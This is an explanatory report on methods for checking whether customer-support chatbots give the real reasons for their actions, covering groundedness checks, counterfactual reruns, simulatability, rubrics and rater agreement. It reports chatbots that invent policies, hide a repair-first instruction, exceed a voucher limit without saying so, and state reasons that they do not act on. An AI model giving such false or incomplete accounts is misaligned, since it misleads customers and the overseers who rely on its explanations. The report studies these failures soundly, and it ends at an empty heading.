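A company can check its chatbot's reasons in ways its customers can't, because it has the policy, the records and the trace, and can rerun the chatbot as often as it likes. Two of the four checks below need only a finished conversation, and the other two need reruns. All the headset counts are invented.

### Do the policy and records support the claims?

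A reviewer checks groundedness by splitting the reply into separate factual claims and looking for each one in the policy text and records given to the chatbot.

groundedness = supported claims ÷ all factual claims

The headset reply makes one such claim, that the refund window has closed. The policy and the purchase record support it, so the reply scores 1 out of 1.

The word "because" adds the claim that the closed window led to the suggestion. Neither the policy nor the purchase record can confirm or refute this claim, so a groundedness check has to leave it out. The headset reply therefore gets full marks without mentioning the repair-first instruction.

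Splitting the reply into claims seems worth the effort. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of text by a small Llama model. They call the rated property faithfulness, but they measure agreement with a reference answer. When a judge model rated each point of a summary on a five-point scale, its average rating correlated with the human ratings at 0.465, compared with 0.164 when it rated the summary as a whole. The human raters also went point by point, which probably favoured the first method.

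The best single metric reached a correlation of 0.815 for short factual answers, but only 0.461 for questions about a conversation. Support chats look more like the conversation task, so people should check a sample of the automatic scores.

### Does the trace contain what the reply cites?

For this check, the reviewer lists the rules and records that a reply cites, finds them in the trace, and confirms that they reached the chatbot before it decided. Over a batch of replies:

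trace match = replies whose cited rules and records all appear before the decision ÷ replies checked

The reason given in the headset reply passes this check because the refund policy and the purchase date both appear in the trace before the reply. The financial-services chatbot would fail because it invented the "audit restriction" it gave as its reason.

The order of events is easy to establish in a system like the one Wu and colleagues built, which picks an action before it writes anything. If one model does everything, the log shows only that the look-up came before the reply, and the model may have chosen a repair before the look-up.

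The reviewer should also list anything in the trace that is missing from the reply. For the headset, that list includes the repair-first instruction, which the team can test next.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a stricter check for models that fill in a structured record before deciding. A program works out which decision the record implies, and the score is the share of cases where the model's decision matches. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the model used the record, because it could have reached the same decision by a shortcut. The researchers therefore also edit the record and check whether the model's decision changes to match.

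### What happens when the cited fact changes?

In the counterfactual test, the team changes the fact that the reply cites, keeps everything else the same, and runs the chatbot many times on both the original and changed inputs.

effect = share of runs with the action before the change − share of runs with the action after it

Karvonen and colleagues measured effects this way. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function with two inputs, named max and min. It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. This effect of 83 percentage points is good evidence that the names caused the mistake.

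The team changes the purchase date so that the headset breaks on day 20, when the shop's policy allows a refund. The team then removes the repair-first instruction as well.

| Day | Repair-first instruction | Runs that suggest a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Present | 20 of 20 |
| 20 | Present | 18 of 20 |
| 20 | Removed | 3 of 20 |

Reopening the refund window lowers the share of repairs from 100% to 90%. Removing the instruction on day 20 lowers it from 90% to 15%. The reply fails the test because it cites the refund window, which has little effect, and omits the instruction, which has a large one.

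There is no natural threshold for how large an effect must be to count. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the effect was at least 50 points, and as not changing it if the effect was 15 points or less. They left out everything in between. By those limits, the purchase date didn't matter and the instruction did. But a shop with thousands of claims might care about an effect of 10 points, since hundreds of customers would get a different offer.

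Researchers often run the test in reverse, adding something to the input and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) inserts a random adjective or adverb, with 20 different insertions for each case. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the insertion, the explanation counts as unfaithful. In an example from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), adding the word "grayish" switched a model from near-certainty in one answer to 93.8% confidence in another, and its explanation didn't mention the word.

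For support teams, company instructions are more useful to insert than random adjectives. A team can add each instruction in turn, then compare how much it changes the replies with how often the replies mention it. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for concepts in a question. If the instruction affects the headset chatbot's replies more than the purchase date does, but the replies always cite the date and never the instruction, customers are not being told the main reason for the suggested action.

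### What if either cause would have been enough?

The counts so far don't rule out that the closed window had an influence on day 34. Suppose the team also runs day 34 without the instruction and gets a repair in 19 of 20 runs. Then the closed window and the instruction are each enough to produce a repair, so removing only one makes little difference. A team that started from the customer's real case and changed one thing at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

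Two measures help check a stated reason against its actual basis. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives formulas for both, taken from earlier work by DeYoung and colleagues. The formulas use *s*(*x*), the probability the model assigns to its prediction when given the full input *x*.

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only the parts that the explanation names)

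comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(everything except those parts)

A good explanation has low sufficiency, because the parts it names are enough to support the prediction on their own. It has high comprehensiveness, because the prediction loses support without them. For the headset, the share of runs that suggest a repair can stand in for the probability:

| The reason names | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
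|---|---|---|
| The closed window | 100% − 95% = 5 points | 100% − 90% = 10 points |
| The repair-first instruction | 100% − 90% = 10 points | 100% − 95% = 5 points |
| Both | 100% − 100% = 0 points | 100% − 15% = 85 points |

The original reply scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness, as would a reply that mentioned only the instruction. The differences between those two rows come from a single run. A reply that gives both reasons scores well on both measures, which further supports using the full reply. Given these counts, the original reason is better described as incomplete than as made up.

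### Chance and unnatural prompts

Herrewijnen and colleagues think existing faithfulness tests don't suit the explanations language models write about themselves. One of their objections is that a model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice, so a single rerun proves very little.

Twenty runs may not be enough either. The gap between 20 repairs and 18 could easily be luck, since a 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −8 to 30 points. With 200 runs of each version and the same percentages, the interval would shrink to about 6 to 15 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the instruction's 75-point effect, even with 20 runs.

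Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can change a model's output. A team can estimate the size of this effect by changing a detail that should be irrelevant, such as the colour of the headset, and seeing how far the suggestions shift. Rastogi's irrelevant sentences served the same purpose. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out unstable behaviour, such as a story whose main character changed from Sarah to Anna after minor edits, and dropped edits that changed several things at once.

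An edit can also produce a conversation that would never happen. If the purchase date moves to 20 days ago but the customer still writes "I bought this five weeks ago", the chatbot may be reacting to the contradiction, so the team needs to change every mention of the date. Removing an instruction can create a similar inconsistency if other instructions refer to it.

Another option is to use real cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) paired existing dataset records that differed in at most two features, partly because invented edits had produced medically inconsistent patients. A shop could look for past customers whose headsets failed on day 20. Those conversations would be natural but would differ from the original in other ways, so the cause of any change would be less certain. Running both kinds of test is probably best if the shop has enough cases.

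### Can a reader predict the next case?

The last check, simulatability, measures whether a reason helps someone predict what the chatbot will do in a related case. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. If a model says that dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim", a reader will expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it then says they don't, the explanation led the reader to a wrong prediction, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

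Mayne and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A predictor sees the question, the answer and a similar new question, and predicts the model's next answer.
3. The predictor tries again after reading the explanation.
4. The model answers the new question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

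normalised gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

A score of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means the reason didn't help, and a negative score means it misled the predictor.

Suppose 20 people read about the day-34 headset and predict what the chatbot would suggest on day 20. The correct prediction is a repair, because the chatbot suggests one in 18 of 20 runs. Without a reason, 12 people predict correctly. After reading "because the refund window has closed", only 6 do, because most now expect a refund. The normalised gain is (0.30 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = −0.75. If 17 predict correctly after reading the full reason, which mentions the repair-first rule, the gain is about 0.63.

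This check also avoids the problem of two sufficient causes, because if the reason misleads readers about day 20, it doesn't matter which cause operated on day 34.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to leave. Every model's explanations helped five predictors, which were also language models, predict its answers, with normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. But 5–15% of explanations led all five to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of "not taking active measures", but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

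People may draw different conclusions from a reason than language models do, so a support team should include some human readers. It should ask them to predict which action the chatbot will suggest, because nobody can predict its exact wording. The team should also test every reply it compares on the same new cases. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), the test cases depend on what each explanation claims, so an explanation making a few simple claims may get an easier test, as the researchers acknowledge.

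It's unclear whether a chatbot can explain its own behaviour better than an outside observer can. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, including stronger ones. They take this as a sign of self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour and each other's, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself. The tasks differed, so both results could be right.

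### Consistency or inner causes?

These checks arguably only compare what the chatbot writes with what it does, and don't examine the computation inside the model. *Position* (2026) describes several faithfulness measures as forms of self-consistency, and *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses observable influence as a proxy for internal computation.

A passed test supports a stated reason only against the alternatives that the team thought to test. For example, two chatbots might both refuse late refunds, one by comparing the purchase date with the policy and the other by responding to phrases such as "last month" in the customer's message. They will behave identically until someone tests a case where the phrase and the date disagree.

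Looking inside the model isn't yet a good substitute for testing the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that read a model's internal activity. None of them helped it predict an edit's effect any better than it could from the transcript alone. The tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

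For a refund dispute, consistent behaviour is probably enough, because the customer and the regulator mainly want to know what would have changed the outcome. Reruns test that directly.

### How far do faithfulness metrics agree?

Metrics agree fairly well when they are computed from the same interventions. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) computed three scores from each set of interventions and found a correlation of at least 0.67 between every pair of scores.

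Metrics based on different tests agree much less. In a small comparison with one model and one dataset, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) found correlations of only about 0.10 to 0.30 between its own metric and existing ones. The researchers expected this because the metrics measure different aspects of faithfulness, but correlations would also be low if some of the metrics measured very little. Shanklin and colleagues show mathematically that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, even without measurement error.

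Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested metrics on cases where they knew the correct reason, because metrics can agree with each other and still be wrong. They created these cases by editing copies of a model so that, for example, one treated Rihanna as a researcher and another treated her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. For each copy, a good metric should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the edit.

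A test of seven metrics on four tasks with two models found that none reliably beat 0.50, the baseline score for guessing. The best metric, which rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, scored significantly above 0.50 in five of eight measurements. Random word insertions scored zero throughout, and simulatability never exceeded 0.077.

Those last results look worse than they are, partly because Zaman and Srivastava counted a tie as a failure, and pass-or-fail metrics produce many ties. Metrics that measured how far the model's probabilities moved did much better than pass-or-fail versions of the same tests, in one case scoring 0.752 instead of 0.030. Support teams therefore have good reason to report how often the action changed over many runs, not just whether it changed once. The models were also small, and on one task the researchers doubt that their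 changes to the models' beliefs fully worked.

In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead tested 11 detection methods against human judgement. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 pieces of step-by-step reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. Each method received an F1 score, up to 100, which is higher when the method catches more unfaithful reasoning and raises fewer false alarms. A judge model that read the whole reasoning did best overall, scoring from 41.6 to 79.2 depending on the model and task. A counterfactual method that inserted mistakes into the reasoning scored from 15.4 to 66.7. It worked best in mathematics, where each step tends to depend on the one before, and poorly where the reasoning contained steps the answer didn't need.

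The comparison probably makes the judge model look better than it is. Like the judge, the experts couldn't see inside the models, so they looked for visible signs, such as skipped steps, in the same text the judge read.

The result also depends on what counts as mentioning the cause. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) reused the answers from his experiment with planted hints to compare three ways of deciding whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 models under a method that mostly searched for key phrases, but seventh when a judge model decided whether the reasoning had relied on the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the phrase-based method credited 883 answers that the judge rejected, while the judge credited only two that the phrase-based method rejected. Similarly, a support reply that mentions "our repair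 policy" in passing could pass or fail depending on the method.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure must be justified by the setting. For the headset customer who wants to know whether the refusal is valid, it may be enough that the closed window alone would have led to the same suggestion. An auditor looking for hidden rules needs to know what happens when the window is open. The shop should decide which of these questions it is answering before it runs the tests. Otherwise, on these counts, it could report only sufficiency and give its chatbot an excellent score.

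## How do existing rubrics score explanations?

Rerunning a chatbot takes time and access to its instructions, so many evaluations rely on a rubric alone. The result then depends on the rubric's wording, what the rater can see, and how item scores are combined, because a single combined score can hide a serious failure on one item.

### What "transparency" covers

Deshpande, Ravi and colleagues (2024), in *GLIDER*, define transparency as a language model's "openness about its capabilities, limitations, and decision-making processes", and propose assessing it by how clear and complete the model's explanations are. GLIDER is a small judge model that scores text on any criterion its user chooses, and this definition is one of 183 behind its training examples. It has no fixed transparency rubric. The user supplies the text, writes a pass criterion and describes what each score means, on a scale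 of 0–1, 1–3 or 1–5. GLIDER returns its reasoning, a list of the phrases that mattered most, and a score. (The reasoning and the phrases are GLIDER's own account of its score, so they could be unfaithful too.)

The invented headset reply is clear. A judge that sees only the reply would probably also call it complete, because nothing in it hints at the repair-first instruction. But if the shop gave GLIDER both the reply and the trace, with a criterion such as "Does the reply mention every instruction that limited the customer's options?", the reply should fail.

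Vague criteria can lead to wrong judgements. In one test, GLIDER checked a text for medical misinformation. The text was only a question in Turkish about whether children under 11 can have a certain medicine, but GLIDER flagged it as an unsupported medical claim because the criterion didn't cover neutral text. Deshpande and colleagues advise users to specify too much rather than too little.

*LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) divides transparency into four dimensions. Its open-source auditing tool converts every score to a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

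- Epistemic transparency is about how sure the model was, based on the probability it gave to each word or part of a word it wrote.
- Factual transparency is about whether retrieved documents support the answer's claims, whether the answer addresses the question, and whether the documents are relevant.
- Process transparency is about the judge models. Several judges score the same answer, and users can see how far they differ.
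- Baseline grounding adds fixed formulas, such as word overlap with a reference answer, which always give the same result for the same text.

Despite its name, "process transparency" covers how the judges reached their scores, not how the chatbot chose a repair, so it wouldn't reveal the repair-first instruction. Three judges could agree perfectly about the headset reply without any of them knowing about the instruction. Word probabilities wouldn't reveal it either, because a chatbot can assign a high probability to the next word in a misleading sentence.

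Mehta (2026), in *HELM*, treats transparency and explanation quality as separate dimensions. HELM is a framework for systems that recommend things like films, books and restaurants. Twelve experts used it to rate replies in 847 test scenarios, giving each criterion a score from 1 to 5. Explanation quality has four criteria:

- Informativeness: does the explanation contain information relevant to the decision?
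- Personalisation: does it fit the user's preferences and situation?
- Faithfulness: does it accurately reflect the reason for the recommendation, without made-up facts?
- Actionability: does it help the user accept, reject or refine the recommendation?

The "Trust & Transparency" dimension instead covers whether the system communicates uncertainty, behaves consistently, names its sources and tells users when it can't help. The short headset reply would score poorly on most of these criteria, while the full reply would score better because it states what the chatbot can't do and what information it lacks.

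The consistency criterion seems promising for finding a hidden instruction, but Mehta's automated test only rewords the user's request by translating it into German and back. The headset chatbot would pass by giving the same incomplete reason each time. A tester would have to change the purchase date rather than the wording to learn about the instruction.

### Faithful to what?

Other rubrics include fidelity, which Rubrik's Cube leaves out. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) collects 12 criteria from earlier research, including faithfulness, plausibility, completeness and conciseness. *AI Explainability Scorecard* (Novack, 2025), published on the website of the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, proposes five criteria. Novack works for Aiceberg, a company that helps businesses build explainability into their AI systems.

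| Rubric | What "faithfulness" means | Scale | What the scorer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The model's actual computation or the provided evidence supports the explanation | 0–1 or 0–10 | The question and the explanation |
| Mehta | The explanation accurately reflects the reason for the recommendation | 1–5 | The conversation and a user profile |
| Lucas and colleagues | The retrieved text supports the claims | 0–1 | The question, the retrieved text and the answer |
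| Novack | The explanation is how the model really made its decision | 1–5 | Not specified |

Li and colleagues' definition joins two tests with "or". Their judge models can't see the computation, so they can only compare the explanation with the question. The sample answer in the prompt gives an explanation 0.95 for faithfulness because it "closely follows logical steps derived from the question". That is a reason to call the explanation sound, but it doesn't show that the model followed those steps. A judge with this prompt could easily give the headset reply a high score.

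Lucas and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean groundedness, so the headset reply again gets full marks. Adding the repair-first instruction to the retrieved text wouldn't lower the score, because the metric doesn't penalize a reply for leaving out relevant facts.

A faithfulness score measures whether an answer agrees with a given text, not whether the answer is true. Deshpande and colleagues gave GLIDER a text that named George R. R. Martin as the author of the Harry Potter books, and an answer that correctly named J. K. Rowling. GLIDER rated the answer unfaithful, as its criterion required.

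Mehta's definition is closer to real faithfulness, but the experts had no access to the systems' actual reasons. They gave GPT-4 the highest faithfulness rating of four systems, at 4.02. An automated check then compared the explanations with facts about the recommended items, such as a film's genre. GPT-4 came third, with 81.7% accuracy. A simpler system that filled in templates reached 97.1%, although the experts had given it only 3.78. (Mehta defines accuracy as a share of claims but describes the other 18.3% as a share of explanations, so it isn't clear how many explanations contained an error.)

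The experts seem to have rewarded GPT-4 partly for writing well. The automated check avoids that problem, but it doesn't test whether the stated reason led to the recommendation either, since a film can be a thriller without that being why the system recommended it.

Novack's wording comes closest to how this report uses "faithfulness", but he applies it to types of AI model. He gives large language models 2 out of 5 because the reasoning they write out doesn't always match how they reached an answer. That is a fair warning, but scoring by model type would give the short headset reply and the full one the same score.

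### Which rubrics could find the hidden instruction?

The table applies each rubric to the short headset reply.

| Rubric | What would probably score well | Could the rubric reveal the repair-first instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Deshpande and colleagues | Clarity | Yes, if the user supplies the trace and a criterion about omissions |
| Lucas and colleagues | A supported claim that answers the customer | No |
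| Mehta | Relevant information with no false facts | Not from the conversation alone |
| Li and colleagues | Plausibility, grammar and conciseness | No |
| Novack | Being easy to read | Only if the rater investigates, for example by comparing day 34 with day 20 |

Even GLIDER with the full trace couldn't show that the instruction produced the suggestion. That takes reruns, which none of the five rubrics requires.

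Asking people which reply they prefer probably wouldn't help measure faithfulness. Li and colleagues took two existing collections of human preferences between pairs of AI answers and trained a program to predict each choice from the scores on the 12 criteria. Using scores from three judge models and from human annotators, they produced eight lists of the five most influential criteria. Correctness is on all eight lists, completeness on seven, plausibility on five and faithfulness on one.

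People may still care about faithfulness. Neither they nor the judges who scored faithfulness could see the models' computation, so the scores may have contained little useful information. The questions were also mostly about mathematics and logic, where a correct explanation is valuable even if the model didn't use it. But these results give no reason to expect that training a company's chatbot on customers' preferences would make its explanations more faithful.

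### Do customer-service tests score the explanation?

In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe a test from Dialpad, which works on customer-support software. They extracted common procedures from about 350,000 real transcripts and turned them into 500 test scenarios, with a simulated customer and imitation versions of the company's software tools. They tested seventeen models.

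Five judge models read each conversation. They classified the outcome and gave scores from 1 to 5 for five other qualities:

- following the workflow
- using tools correctly
- complying with guardrails, meaning the limits on what the chatbot may do
- communicating well
- resolving the case efficiently

The judges also flagged hallucinated actions, such as claiming to have completed a task that the chatbot hadn't done.

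None of the items is specifically about explaining the suggested action. Communication quality is the closest, so a judge who noticed a poor explanation might lower that score. But that score doesn't affect whether the conversation passes. A chatbot could score 1 out of 5 for communication and still pass if it followed the workflow, respected the guardrails and reached an acceptable outcome.

In the invented headset case, this kind of rubric would treat the repair-first instruction as part of the workflow. The chatbot would gain marks for obeying it and lose none for not mentioning it, so a judge who knows about a hidden instruction can still give full marks to a reply that conceals it. If the shop had also told the chatbot to keep the instruction secret, revealing it could lower the guardrail score.

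The flag for hallucinated actions might not catch an invented reason. When Cursor's chatbot made up a login policy, for example, it didn't claim to have done anything. A judge might lower another score for the made-up policy, but the rubric has no separate flag for false policies.

PersonaChatBench comes closer to scoring explanations because one of its simulated customers wants a reason, but its judge couldn't see the look-up results. The judge would be better at catching unsupported reasons if it could also read the trace, as the judge at Nubank did.

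### Turning items into one number

The simplest method is to add up the item scores and divide by the number of items. A weighted average lets some items count for more:

weighted average = sum of (weight × item score) ÷ sum of the weights

*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* also uses some negative weights, so that a reply loses points for an error.

In a rubric with a gate, the reply fails, or can't score above a set limit, if its score on one essential item is too low, however high its other scores are.

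The three headset replies in the next table and their scores are invented. The short reply is the original one. The blunt reply is "Repair-first policy applies. Refund window also closed." The full reply explains both rules and offers to pass the case on. The raters have seen the rerun results, so they give the short reply only 2 for faithfulness.

| Item (1–5) | Short reply | Blunt reply | Full reply |
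|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Answers the customer's question | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Grounded | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Actionable | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Faithful | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Average with faithfulness counted twice | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Gate: faithfulness must be at least 4 | Fail | Pass | Pass |

On a plain average, the short reply scores 4 out of 5, higher than the blunt one. Counting faithfulness twice puts the blunt reply ahead, but the short reply would still pass if the shop accepted anything above 3.5. Only the gate rejects the short reply. The blunt reply passes the gate even though many customers would dislike it, so the shop would still need the other scores to choose between replies that pass.

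The more items a rubric has, the less one failure affects a plain average. If a reply gets 1 for faithfulness and 5 for everything else, its average with *n* items is

5 − 4 ÷ *n*

If a rubric averages its items, an explanation that scores 1 out of 5 for faithfulness and 5 on everything else averages 4.2 with five items and about 4.7 with 12. Adding items for politeness, grammar and tone therefore makes an unfaithful reason harder to notice.

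Novack's published scores have this problem. Large language models get 2 for faithfulness and 1 for consistency, but 5 for being understandable and 5 for being easy to use. With another 2 for how far their explanations help engineers, they average 3. He gives transformers, the kind of neural network that large language models are built on, a higher faithfulness score of 3 but an overall score of only 2.6. So the models that write readable explanations do better overall, despite being rated less faithful. (An average of 3 out of 5 is also worse than it may look. On a scale that starts at 1, it is the halfway point, not 60%.)

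### Does a geometric mean help?

Mehta combines the five dimension scores with a geometric mean to keep high scores from masking low ones. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the scores' product, so a very low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average.

However, the rubric averages faithfulness with three other criteria into one explanation score before it takes the geometric mean, so a very low faithfulness score lowers the overall score only slightly. If the experts had given GPT-4 a 1 for faithfulness instead of 4.02, its explanation score would have fallen from 4.21 to about 3.5, but its overall score would have fallen by only about 0.15 points, from 3.9 to 3.8.

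Applying the formula directly to the invented replies doesn't solve the problem either. The short reply gets about 3.8 and the blunt one 3.6, because the blunt reply also has a very low score. The formula treats any low score the same way, whether the reply is unfaithful or merely unhelpful. A shop that considers faithfulness essential has to build that judgement into the rubric.

### What gates do in practice

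Laskar and colleagues pass a conversation only if it meets five conditions. It must end in an acceptable outcome, score at least 4 for workflow, score at least 4 for guardrails, contain no hallucinated action, and pass a set of automatic checks, such as whether the chatbot used every required tool.

The gate changes the results considerably. GPT-5.4, the best model, averages almost 4 out of 5 across the five scored qualities but passes only 45.0% of conversations. Ranking models by pass rate instead of average score can also change their order. Of two Alibaba models, Qwen3-14B has a slightly higher average than Qwen3.5-9B (3.11 against 3.04), largely because it communicates better, but Qwen3.5-9B passes more often (21.6% against 14.4%).

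A gate's reliability depends on the evidence used to score the reply. Suppose the judge of the short headset reply never sees the trace and gives the reply 5 for faithfulness because it sounds right. The average rises to 4.6, and the reply passes the gate. The gate may then do more harm than a plain average, because the shop could claim that every reply had passed a faithfulness test.

Gates also increase the effect of rating mistakes. Suppose a good reply must pass five gates, and raters wrongly fail it on each one 5% of the time. If those mistakes are independent, the reply will be wrongly rejected about 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). With a plain average, most of these mistakes would lower the score only slightly. A shop should therefore use few gates, and only for failures serious enough to justify rejecting a reply.

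A reply can pass a faithfulness threshold even if it contains an invented rule. In an example from Lucas and colleagues, an engineer improves a system until its faithfulness score exceeds a target such as 0.85. A reply with six supported claims and one invented refund rule scores 6 ÷ 7, or about 0.86, which is above that target. The reply would score 0 if the invented rule were its only claim. It makes more sense to fail any support reply that contains an invented rule, however many true statements surround it.

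People can also misread a numerical score. In the same example, Lucas and colleagues say a faithfulness score of 0.6 means that three of five claims are unsupported, but by their own definition it means that three are supported.

Explanations don't always need a single overall score. Li and colleagues rank models separately on each criterion using Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a ranking. In one set of questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat the generally stronger GPT-4 on arithmetic accuracy, which an overall ranking would have hidden. A support team could similarly report faithfulness separately from the average of the other items, and leave that score blank for replies that nobody has tested with reruns.

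## Do raters agree, and can an empty reason score well?

A transparency score of 4 means little if the next rater would have given the same reply a 2. Raters agree closely on some explanation scores and hardly at all on others. Even when they agree, the reply they scored may give the customer no information.

### Two measures of agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two raters place the same replies. If there are no ties among *n* replies, the formula is

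ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Suppose two people rank the four invented headset replies, which range from no reason to the full reason. They agree on the best and the worst but swap the middle two. Each middle reply differs by one rank, so the squared differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8. The correlation can range from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical orders.

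Rank correlation doesn't measure whether one rater is more generous than another. If one person scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though they disagree on every score.

Krippendorff's alpha does penalise that kind of difference:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

For numerical scores, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same reply. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the batch.

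In the invented example below, two raters each score ten replies in two separate batches.

| | Batch of similar replies | Batch of varied replies |
|---|---|---|
| Eight replies with identical ratings | All 5 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 |
| The other two replies | 4 and 5; 5 and 4 | 4 and 5; 5 and 4 |
| Observed disagreement | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.19 | 4.21 |
| Alpha | −0.06 | 0.95 |

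The raters disagree about two replies in each batch, by one point each time. In the first batch almost every rating is a 5, so random pairs of ratings would match about as often as the real ones do, and alpha is roughly zero. The scores therefore can't be used to tell which of ten similar replies is the weakest. Each rater picked a different one, but that doesn't mean they were careless.

A shop whose replies are mostly decent could easily get a low alpha even with a good rubric. This may partly explain the near-zero alphas for CARRE's explanations, since the judge models' average scores for them were all above 4.

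### ServiceBench and three kinds of fairness

Researchers who study customer complaints often use justice theory, which separates three things people care about after a company lets them down: how the company treated them (interactional justice), how it handled the case (procedural justice), and what they got in the end (distributive justice). A headset customer could get a courteous reply and a reasonable repair and still feel the process was unfair because nobody explained it.

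*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns this theory into a test called ServiceBench. Its 2,500 cases are built from complaints that real customers posted on X to airlines, hotels, restaurants, retailers, and ride-hailing and delivery companies. A simulated customer knows the whole story and reveals it gradually, while the chatbot starts with a short summary and the company's record. Afterwards, a judge model, usually OpenAI's GPT-5, scores each kind of justice from 1 to 5, and the overall score is the plain average.

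Procedural justice is the closest of the three to a transparency score. The judge's instructions describe a good process as "clear, transparent, and credible" and reward a chatbot that can "explain what is known, what remains uncertain, and what can realistically happen next". These criteria cover facts, uncertainty and next steps, but not why the chatbot chose one outcome over another.

Reasons for the outcome fall under distributive justice instead. A chatbot that offers no money can still score well there if it gives "a fair explanation, review process, or practical guidance", so the explanation is optional. The instructions don't tell raters to check whether the stated reason is the real one.

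ServiceBench's chatbots have hidden instructions that let them offer up to 200 dollars in vouchers or credit as an apology, but require them to start with the lowest reasonable amount. The judge is given the rules on remedies, with instructions to use them to check the outcome, not whether the chatbot disclosed them.

In one conversation, a customer had paid 399 dollars for an airline lounge membership that didn't cover her trip. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B offered her 50 dollars, then 200, then 300, and then 200 again as a "final goodwill gesture". The 300-dollar offer exceeded the chatbot's 200-dollar limit, which is probably why it went back to 200. But it never mentioned a limit, and the customer left to dispute the charge with her bank. Saying "I can't go above 200 dollars, and I made a mistake when I offered 300" would have been better than giving no reason, though she might well have left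 anyway.

Three people independently scored 200 of the conversations. The table shows how well their rankings matched on average, and how well two judge models matched the three people's combined ratings. Brackets show the average gaps in points.

| | People with each other | GPT-5 with people | Llama 3.3 70B with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactional | 0.808 | 0.831 (0.35) | 0.793 (0.70) |
| Procedural | 0.825 | 0.813 (0.42) | 0.778 (0.76) |
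| Distributive | 0.772 | 0.789 (0.37) | 0.761 (0.59) |

These are high correlations for such subjective questions, and the human raters agreed most on procedural justice. GPT-5 looks as reliable as a person, but the comparison slightly overstates its reliability because combining three people's ratings cancels out some of their individual quirks, making the combined rating easier to match than any one person's.

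Llama ranks the conversations almost as well as GPT-5 does, but its scores are much further from the human scores. When Ng and colleagues had four judges score the same conversations by GPT-5, the average scores ranged from 3.64 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) to 4.48 (Qwen3-32B). A company that required an average of 4 would therefore pass or fail the same chatbot depending on which judge it chose.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest of the seven chatbots, at about 3.4 to 3.7 overall in each industry. All seven scored higher for distributive justice, which means finding a suitable remedy, than for the other two kinds, which cover how they handled the person and the process. For example, a hotel guest had to change rooms at 1 a.m. because nobody could turn off her shower. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave her a refund and a 100-dollar credit but ignored her question about why maintenance couldn't fix it. She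 accepted, but said she still wished there had been more explanation.

Giving the chatbots written procedures helped. GPT-5's score for procedural justice rose from 3.35 to 3.83, and the other three models in that experiment improved too.

### Can a judge model rate transparency?

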